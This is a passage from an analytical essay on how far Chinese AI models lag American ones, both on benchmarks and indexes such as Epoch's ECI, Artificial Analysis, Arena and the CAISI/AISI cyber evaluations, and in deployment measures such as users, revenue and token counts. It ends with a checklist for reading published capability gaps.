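The main reason is that Epoch uses a lenient test of whether an open-weight model has caught up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch bootstraps them by drawing random samples from its benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculating all the scores for each sample. If the open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch counts it as having caught up, even when the closed model is very probably better.

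Epoch says the lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. The lenient test thus accounts for two of the three missing months. On average, an open-weight model can be roughly 2.3 points behind, or about two months of progress, and still count as level.

The remaining month is small enough to come from rounding and from how Epoch dates the match. Epoch measures the lag from the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, which makes the lag shorter. The 8-point average is also uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months.

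Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The same gap can therefore be described as four, six, seven or eight and a half months, with no arithmetic error in any of these figures.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet Epoch's headline figures put Chinese models seven months behind and open-weight models only four. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the US–China series allows a difference of just one point, worth less than a month, and covers an earlier period. When Epoch applied its open-weight method to January 2023 through October 2025, it got a lag of three months. Some of the difference between the Chinese and open-weight lags was real, since the best open-weight model in mid-2024 was American, Meta's Llama 3.1.

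Converting a score gap into months can also make the lag look too short. On September 1, 2026, the best American model, Claude Fable 5, was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, that is 4.4 months, but the lag measured from the dates was 6.8 months. No American model in Epoch's data had beaten Claude Fable 5 since its release in June, so the score gap had stopped growing while the lag measured from the dates continued to grow.

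### Error bars

Epoch gives Kimi K3 a 90 percent range of 154.7 to 159.7. If its true score were at the top of this range, the September 1 lag would be 5.9 months instead of 6.8. At the bottom, Kimi K3 would be 8.7 months behind, but the national lag would stay at 6.8 months because Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 156.4, would then be the best Chinese model, and it also matches GPT-5.3 Codex. The American scores are uncertain too, so a gap of a month or two between published lags may not reflect a real difference.

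The best American score rises in steps, so a tiny change in a score can change the measured lag by months. In the data Epoch used in May, GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150. If a Chinese model must score at least as high as an American one to match it, GLM-5.1 had not matched GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so it trailed by eight months at its release. By September Epoch had revised GLM-5.1's score to 150.85, above both GPT-5 and the slightly better GPT-5 Pro. The earliest American model it had not matched was then Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, which reduced the lag to less than five months.

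Other errors all tend to make the measured lag too short. Epoch warns that its estimate of the open-weight lag is probably too low, because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and because the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. Both problems probably affect the US–China estimate too, since it relies on many of the same benchmarks and compares mostly the same kinds of models.

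### Gaps that are still open

The lags so far are measured back from a Chinese model. The table instead measures forward from each leading American model to show how long a Chinese model took to reach the same score, using Epoch's September scores and no tolerance.

| American leader | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
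| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by September 1 | More than 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | None by September 1 | More than 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | None by September 1 | More than 2.8 |

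The seven completed gaps average 7.1 months and seem to be getting shorter, but part of that trend arises because a recent gap can be completed only if it is short. A model released in February 2026, for example, could have a completed gap by September 1 only if a Chinese model matched it in under seven months. The average leaves out any slower cases that are still open.

When Epoch's published series ended in December 2025, eight months had passed without a Chinese model surpassing o3. That gap closed in January 2026 at 9.4 months, the longest in the table.

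A gap that is still open may also be closer to closing than it looks. Kimi K3 was 1.2 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, well within the margin of error, and would probably count as having caught up under the lenient test that Epoch uses for open-weight models.

### Whether the lag has widened

The Decoder interpreted CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between American and Chinese models, but noted that the gap had stayed about the same on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Based on Epoch's scores, whether the gap is widening appears to depend on the date and on whether the gap is measured in points or months.

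| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Score gap (points) | Time lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| December 31, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| April 24, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 6.5 |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

The lag in this table follows Epoch's one-point rule and is counted from the release of the matching American model. The score gap and the lag both grew a lot during 2025, but the starting date exaggerates the growth because DeepSeek released R1 that day, when China was unusually close. In early 2026 the lag shrank by two months, while the score gap widened to 10.7 points by April 24, the day V4 came out and the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CAISI therefore tested V4 when the American lead in points was especially large. By September the score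 gap had halved, but the lag was slightly longer than in April.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that the lag had shortened in cybersecurity, the only area its study covered. GLM-5.2 and V4 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. This is surprising because cybersecurity was V4's weakest subject in CAISI's tests. CAISI had also found Chinese models weak in this area before. In its late 2025 tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but scored 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

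Tom's Hardware argued in November that the lag could now grow to as much as nine months. This forecast starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and adds an allowance for tighter limits on renting chips and better defenses against distillation. By November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so both countries' best-so-far lines had probably moved since Epoch's September data.

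## Why published model gaps disagree

Published gaps can differ widely even for one model in one month. NDTV reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its release in July 2026. A week later, British and American government testers announced that the model had not built the most serious kind of software exploit in any of their 41 tests, while the best American models succeeded in about half. Both results can be right because the tests measured different skills. Other gaps disagree because analysts expressed them differently, used different versions of an index, or compared different models.

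### Ratings and percentages

Stanford's 2.7 percent compares two Arena ratings from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 had 39 fewer. Only the difference in points carries information. The ratings work like those in chess:

chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

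where *d* is the difference in points. For 39 points the chance is 56 percent, so in 100 comparisons voters would choose the American model's answer about 56 times, leaving ties aside. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was 0.4 percent behind OpenAI's o1. That is about 6 points, or a 51 percent chance. Opus 4.6 had a much larger lead over Z.ai's GLM-5 on Arena's separate coding leaderboard, at 1,567 to 1,449 according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, which works out to 66 percent.

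The 39-point gap is also equivalent to about five months of progress at the recent American rate. The American rating in Stanford's comparison rose from about 1,406 to 1,503 in the thirteen months to March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. This estimate is rough because ratings can drift as new models join, but the gap that Stanford called "effectively closed" could well be the same one that other analysts describe as half a year.

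Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, gets its percentages from LiveBench, which scores models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 2.3-point difference is 3 percent of Anthropic's score. This percentage is somewhat meaningful because a model that gets nothing right scores zero on LiveBench, but it changes if one counts failures instead of successes. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's missed 14 percent more.

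Such percentages also shrink as scores approach 100. If an American model's odds of solving a task are always double a Chinese model's, they might score 67 and 50 on a hard test, a gap of 25 percent. The same models might score 95 and 90 on an easy test, a gap of 5 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence's gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before it fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Some of that decline is presumably real, but without the scores behind the earlier percentages, outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from this ceiling. The figure also compares only the best model from each country, so it doesn't reflect that just three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

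China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of 3 percent from Bloomberg and 2.7 percent from Stanford. These figures are close only because Stanford's is six months older. It dates from March, when Bloomberg Intelligence's own measure of the gap was probably still above 9 percent, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

### Revised indexes

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines their results on about ten benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. It replaces benchmarks that have become too easy, which can change every model's score. A revision in January 2026 cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat.

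Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August, as Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60* records, but only 44 in September on version 4.3 of the index. The model hadn't become worse. American scores fell too, though by less:

| Model | July | August | September (version 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 62 | 50 |
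| Kimi K3 | 57 | 60 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 60 | 44 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 53 | 34 |
| Best American minus best Chinese | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The US lead in the Artificial Analysis ranking grew from 3 points in August to 9 in September, partly because Artificial Analysis revised its tests. Opus 5 led Kimi K3 by 3 points before the revision and by 7 after it, so the new tests account for 4 of the 6 extra points. The other 2 came from better American models, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first place.

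The company had made two revisions within a few weeks. The first doubled the weight of private test sets to 40 percent "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and dropped a science benchmark that the top models had mastered. Chinese developers may have trained more heavily for the old public tests and lost that advantage. But harder tests also tend to widen the gaps between models that score similarly on easier ones. The scores fit either explanation, since GLM-5.2, the weakest model in the table, lost the most points.

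In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware. The 18-point gap is twice September's, but the index had changed again. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Determining how much of the increase is real would require scores for the same American and Chinese models on both versions. For the same reason, Kimi K3's 44 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 don't show that Moonshot improved by only three points.

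Tom's Hardware attributes part of the change to added benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge and penalizes invented answers. But that benchmark was already in the index in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 64.9.

### Different tasks

The gap also depends heavily on the subject. The table compares GLM-5.2 with whichever of three American models did best (Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5), using results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

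| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Best American score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 39.3 | 70.5 | 31.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
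| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 97.8 | 98.7 | 0.9 |

A report based on the three mathematics tests would show almost no gap between the countries. Models from both get nearly everything right, so the tests are little help in telling which country's models are better at mathematics.

Cybersecurity has some of the largest gaps in the table, but it is one of GLM-5.2's better subjects when the gap is measured in months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cybersecurity, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Then, in April, the American models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing in 2023. A Chinese model could therefore match the best American model of February and still be far behind the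 best one of June.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI combines two kinds of test to reach its finding of a four-to-seven-month gap. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. The other is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Chinese model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the network attack |
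|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | More than 7 months |

On the network attack, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best American models for cybersecurity even when it came out. V4's lag on that test is therefore longer than the published range. AISI gives its network tests less weight because it has only a few of them, and a model with the hacking skills may still fail one by losing track of a long plan.

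*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the newest American models. In The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack, K3 scored 32 percent, compared with an American average of 76 percent reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers' estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is uncertain because it relies on ExploitBench alone.

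Kimi K3's lag at its release varies just as much outside cybersecurity. The figures are from scaling01.

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Designing web pages, judged by Arena's voters | None (ranked first) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | More than 7 months |

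The second row means that K3's score fell between those of Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. Short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a job, made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI doesn't use hand-chosen weights. The choice of index affects forecasts even more than it affects estimates of the current lag. If recent trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

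Moonshot's own results made K3 look stronger. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity. Other omissions work against Chinese models. The Artificial Analysis index is mostly text and in English, so it would miss any advantage these models have in Chinese.

### Which models, which dates and what price

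Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presented this as a figure about China. On September 1, the date of Mozilla's data, China's best model was 6.8 months behind on the ECI.

The US–China and open–closed comparisons can include different models. Alibaba's Qwen 4 is Chinese but closed, while Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, is open-weight. Mozilla also measured ability differently, fitting trends to data from METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

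Unreleased and restricted models also complicate the comparison. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its employees had some version of it from February 24. The public got a model of almost the same ability, Fable 5, on June 9. Including Mythos Preview doesn't change how far back we have to look to find K3's equal, because K3 is well below it. But it does affect estimates of how long China will take to catch up. On scaling01's fitted trend, Chinese models reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, which is over 12 months after Anthropic's employees got it, 11 months after the announcement and less than nine months after the release of Fable 5.

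Testers can also get different versions of the same model. CAISI tested the American models with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, to measure their maximum capabilities. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 as customers use it, and Anthropic's safety system sent about 8 percent of the tasks to the older Opus 4.8.

Release dates probably make the lag look shorter than it would if analysts counted from the end of training. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, partly for safety testing. Chinese developers can use that time to keep improving their models. The correction is simple:

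lag in training = lag in release + American delay − Chinese delay

For example, if American developers wait six weeks before releasing a model and Chinese developers wait one, the September lag of 6.8 months becomes about eight. Companies deciding which model to buy can ignore this correction, but it matters to governments trying to work out how capable each country's unreleased models are.

Most rankings let each model use as much computing as it can, whatever the price. Comparing models at equal prices can reverse the order. On tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, AISI estimated that V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50, so one Opus attempt costs as much as about 45 V4 attempts. If V4 had a 10 percent chance of solving a harder task, 45 independent attempts would succeed at least once 99 percent of the time. Repeated attempts are useful only if the user can recognize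 a correct answer, and they don't help when the chance of success is close to zero, as it seems to be for K3 with the most serious exploits.

A US model can be cheaper than a Chinese model of similar ability. In July GPT-5.6 Luna matched GLM-5.2's score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index at $0.21 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32. But soon afterwards an updated DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at about $0.03 per task, and every better model cost at least $0.40, according to a chart shared by the software developer Simon Willison.

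### Biased testers and tuned models

Critics have some reason to distrust CAISI. It is part of efforts by its parent agency, NIST, to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the Trump administration directed it to evaluate Chinese models. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, the private CAISI test on which GLM-5.2 did worst relative to American models.

But CAISI also made some choices that helped GLM-5.2. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's results on two benchmarks, and it said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag in cyber also agrees with AISI's. AISI isn't a completely independent check, since it belongs to an allied government and worked with CAISI on the Kimi K3 tests. But it isn't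 clear which result would suit CAISI, because officials who want tighter controls on China could benefit from making Chinese models look close behind. CAISI's interest in the result is a good reason to be careful with PortBench, but a weaker reason to reject CAISI's overall estimate of a six-month lag, which is close to what Epoch AI finds for Chinese models.

Critics accuse Chinese developers of tuning their models to benchmarks, so that the models do worse in real use than their scores suggest. Z.ai has a motive to do this because its benchmark scores affect the price of its Hong Kong-listed shares. It ranked GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.7 in coding ability. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 42 percent on PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

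As with DeepSeek V4, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same two scores. Interconnects thinks Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, but considers Z.ai's published GLM-5.3 scores genuine. Its explanation is that GLM-5.3 is a narrower model, because Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable uses, such as coding, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve many kinds of customers.

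The cyber results also count against tuning as the main explanation. Z.ai published no cybersecurity scores for GLM-5.2, so it had little reason to tune the model for cybersecurity tests, yet the model's lag on them was shorter than its overall lag. Tuning probably explains part of the difference between public and private tests, but the available scores can't separate its effect from that of narrow training. Both have much the same effect for users whose work isn't like the benchmarks.

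### A checklist for any published gap

1. Find the names of the two models, their scores and the date. A percentage without the scores behind it can't be checked.
2. Convert the gap into something meaningful. For Arena ratings, this is how often voters prefer one model. For test scores near 100, compare the errors as well as the successes.
3. If the gap has changed, check whether the index has too. If so, follow the same two models from the old version to the new one.
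4. Look at the tasks. A test on which the best models score above 95 percent can't show much of a gap, and an average may hide a large gap in one subject.
5. Check whether a figure in months looks back to an older American model or forecasts when China will match the newest one.
6. Check whether the comparison is between Chinese and American models or between open-weight and closed ones, and whether it includes models the public can't use.
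7. Find out whether the dates are those of release, announcement or the end of training.
8. See how much each model was allowed to spend, and whether the ranking would change at equal prices.
9. Ask who chose the tests, whether developers could have trained on them, and whether a tester with different interests got a similar result.

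## Measuring how widely each country's AI is used

A model can lead every ranking and still have few users, while a weaker one serves hundreds of millions. Some analysts therefore judge the US–China lead by deployment, meaning how much people use each country's AI. But the word covers four different things:

- **Use inside a country**, whoever made the model. It could make the economy more productive and give workers experience with AI.
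- **Foreign use of a country's models.** It could bring influence over technical standards and over customers who come to depend on its products.
- **Revenue**, which pays for chips and researchers.
- **Work done by AI**, meaning the tasks it completes and what they are worth. This is closest to the economic benefit but the hardest to measure.

China has far more domestic AI users than the US, but American labs earn far more money than Chinese ones. Which country's AI is used more abroad depends on how one counts, and nobody has a good measure of how much work each country's AI does.

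### Users and companies

China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of its population, according to the China Internet Network Information Center's half-yearly survey report, *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). By June 2026 the number had passed 700 million, more than half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Stanford's AI Index puts the American rate at 28.3 percent, which works out to fewer than 100 million people, though its definition of a user may differ.

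CNNIC counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the previous six months. Someone who once had a phone assistant rewrite a message counts as much as a programmer who uses AI all day. ChinaTalk therefore treats CNNIC's figure of 602 million as a ceiling and guesses that 175 to 240 million people use AI regularly. CNNIC's data on time spent also suggest that much use is light. Users averaged 143 minutes a month in AI companies' own apps (less than five minutes a day) and six minutes a month in phone makers' built-in assistants.

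According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice that number each week. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) that more than 200 million people use Doubao every day.

| Users | Who they are | How often | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 602 million | People in China, any product | At least once in six months | December 2025 |
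| 175 to 240 million | People in China, any product | Regularly | April 2026 |
| About 380 million | Doubao users | Monthly | 2026 |
| More than 200 million | Doubao users | Daily | First half of 2026 |
| More than 760 million | ChatGPT users worldwide | Weekly | 2026 |

China has up to four fifths as many users as ChatGPT according to the first row, but less than a third according to the second. Neither comparison measures the gap between the two countries, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many Americans use other products.

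Comparing individual products over the same period makes more sense. An app's weekly user count must fall between its daily and monthly counts, so Doubao has between 200 and 380 million weekly users. ChatGPT therefore has at least twice as many weekly users, and perhaps four times as many. ChinaTalk's range also now seems too low, since Doubao's daily users alone already fall within it.

Counts of companies have similar problems. CNNIC cites a survey by IDC, a market research firm, in which the share of Chinese industrial firms using large models or AI agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. But in mid-2026 China's industry ministry put AI adoption at just over 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). The two figures probably cover different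 firms or define use differently, since adoption is unlikely to have fallen by a third in a year.

ChinaTalk roughly estimates that Chinese businesses use AI models about 40 percent as much as American businesses do, but there is little other evidence comparing the two countries. Company disclosures don't help much because they use different units. Microsoft has 15 million paid seats, each for one employee, while Alibaba Cloud reportedly had 300,000 business customers for its AI platform in 2024, each of which could be an entire company.

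### Foreign use and open-weight models

OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account, publishes how many tokens each model processes. In the week of October 19 to 25, 2026, Chinese models processed 93.5 trillion tokens and American models 22.5 trillion, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. Chinese models had been ahead for 26 weeks in a row.

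However, OpenRouter's total for the week was 188 trillion tokens, 72 trillion more than the US and Chinese figures combined. Those figures may include only the most popular models. If all the remaining tokens went to American models, the US would have had 94.5 trillion and been slightly ahead. That is unlikely, but it means China could have anywhere from no lead to a four-to-one lead.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual sample. It processes about as many tokens worldwide in a week as ByteDance's Doubao models process in a day. Developers who shop around for cheap models are more likely to use it than a bank with an OpenAI contract. Some of the use is free, including all 13.7 trillion tokens of MiniMax M3.1 Flash (Free), the third most popular model that week.

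Downloads are an even weaker measure of use. China's industry ministry claims that Chinese open-source models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to Xinhua. That is more than the world's population, so it isn't the number of users. A company's software may download the same model again each time it starts a new server, and one downloaded copy can serve a million people or none.

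Open-weight use would be hard to assign to a country even with perfect data. Suppose an insurance company in Ohio downloads Z.ai's GLM-5.3, runs it on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, and uses it to process claims. This use counts as Chinese by the model's origin but as American by revenue, because Amazon gets paid and Z.ai doesn't. It also counts as American by chips used and by work done. If the company retrains the model and sells it under another name, outsiders may not know that it was originally Chinese.

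Conversely, an American who uses DeepSeek's own app is probably using chips in China, since ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek serves its many foreign users from Chinese hardware. A useful count would therefore list the country of the developer, the chips and the user separately.

### Revenue

China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. But a widely used app can earn very little. Doubao reportedly earned less than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions. That is less than a tenth of a cent per daily user.

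Low Chinese prices explain part of the gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, compared prices after adjusting for different ways of billing. The average price was 13.46 yuan in China and 117.8 yuan for typical models launched overseas since the start of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). At those prices, a Chinese company with a tenth of an American competitor's revenue would sell almost nine tenths as many tokens.

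Revenue therefore understates how much people use Chinese models, but it is still a good guide to what labs can afford to spend on chips. At CAICT's average prices, the American models in the OpenRouter figures, with a quarter of the tokens, would bring in about twice as much money as the Chinese ones. This is a rough calculation because OpenRouter's customers probably choose cheaper models than average.

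### China's 140 trillion tokens a day

Tokens are the most common measure of how much work AI does. On March 24, 2026, Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration (NDA), said that China was using more than 140 trillion a day, as reported by Zhu, in *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*. There are several such figures from Chinese agencies:

| Date | Tokens per day |
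|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion |
| Start of 2025 | More than 1 trillion |
| June 2025 | More than 30 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | More than 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | About 500 trillion (CAICT) |

These numbers don't fit together well. The official total for 2025 was 21.1 quadrillion tokens, or 21,100 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). If daily use rose steadily from 1 trillion to 30 trillion in the first half of the year, that half would account for only about 2,800 trillion. Daily use in the second half would then have to average 99 trillion, so it would have reached its year-end level in July. The annual total probably covers more than the daily figures.

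CAICT's 500 trillion also seems to come from a broader count. CAICT describes it as nearly four times the December level, which implies more than 125 trillion a day in December, compared with the NDA's 100 trillion.

It isn't clear exactly what the NDA includes in its total. NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push* reports that the agency said in November it would improve standards for measuring and billing tokens, which can represent audio and video as well as text. IDC counted only 1,944 trillion tokens on China's public clouds in 2025, about one eleventh of the official total, according to World Journal's *AI推理需求爆發 中企搶建Token工廠 火山引擎市占奪冠* (2026).

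The rest may come from companies' use of their own models, which the official total probably includes along with what they sell to customers. IDC gave ByteDance's cloud business 49.5 percent of the public-cloud total, or 2.6 trillion tokens a day. But ByteDance announced in June 2026 that its Doubao models were processing 180 trillion a day, more than ten times as many as a year earlier. If growth was close to tenfold, they were already processing well over 10 trillion a day in mid-2025. Most of those tokens must be outside IDC's count, presumably in ByteDance's own apps.

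We can also check the claim against China's supply of chips. ChinaTalk assumed one H100e serving business customers processes about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would take 7.3 million H100e, more than twice the 2.8 million ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. CAICT's 500 trillion would take 26 million, more than the world had at the end of 2025. Either the official totals are inflated or most of these tokens take much less computing than ChinaTalk assumed.

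Tokens that need little compute are a plausible explanation, because compute per token varies widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, needs nearly four times as much as V4-Flash because it has nearly four times as many active parameters. Reading a prompt also takes less chip time per token than writing an answer, since a chip can process many prompt tokens at once but has to write the answer one token at a time.

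Agents also read many tokens more than once. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) gives the example of a question about how to travel from Beijing to Shanghai, which takes very few tokens. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) explains that agents, by contrast, repeatedly look up information, reread what they have done and call software tools. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, works through 20 steps, and adds 2,000 tokens after each one. If it rereads everything at every step, it reads 580,000 tokens, although only 48,000 of them are different. Developers can save the results of earlier reading so that rereading takes little computation, but a token count may still include all the repeats.

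More tokens don't necessarily mean more valuable work, either. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) pointed out that making a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article. Better models can also do the same work with fewer tokens. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max needs almost half as many tokens per attempt at agent tasks while scoring higher, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*, a column on a South Korean news site. If every Chinese company switched to models like this, China's token count could fall even if AI did the same amount of work.

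The closest American figures come from OpenAI. According to ChinaTalk, about 200 organizations each used more than 1 trillion OpenAI tokens a year, and roughly 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. Together they used at least 290 trillion a year, or 0.8 trillion a day. This total is not comparable with China's 140 trillion because it is a minimum and covers only the largest business customers of one company.

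### Whether deployment matters most

According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the US is betting that having the most capable models will give it a lasting advantage, while China is betting that widespread adoption, low-cost models and AI built into physical systems will matter more. By supplying AI to much of the developing world, China could gain data, influence over standards and political leverage. JPMorganChase thinks China is making gains where they are hardest to reverse.

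A country's firms can save more by using weaker models widely than by using the best models narrowly. For example, if a fifth of a country's firms cut their costs by 10 percent using the best models, the average saving across firms of equal size is 2 percent. If half the firms in another country save 6 percent with weaker models, the average is 3 percent. A model that is six months behind may be good enough for most office and factory work. But JPMorganChase also notes that the productivity gains needed to justify American investment in AI haven't yet shown up in the economy as a whole, so the size of the economic gain is uncertain.

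Qian replies that people confuse deployment with frontier capability, meaning what the most advanced models can do. Americans who oppose slowing AI development, Qian says, point to China's strength in commercialization, open-weight models and adoption, though much of this isn't critical to frontier progress. Qian also thinks such claims often mistake ambitions for achievements and treat a few examples as representative. For instance, Global Times reports that an AI agent cut response times by 30 percent at a public service hotline in northeast China, but we can't infer from one hotline how well AI works at others.

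Wide use also can't make up for abilities a model lacks. Kimi K3 would not get better at building the most serious software exploits if ten times as many people used it to write emails.

Deployment could still help a country reach the frontier indirectly, by bringing its labs money or data. Both effects look limited for China so far. Its labs earn little, and a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send data back to the developer.

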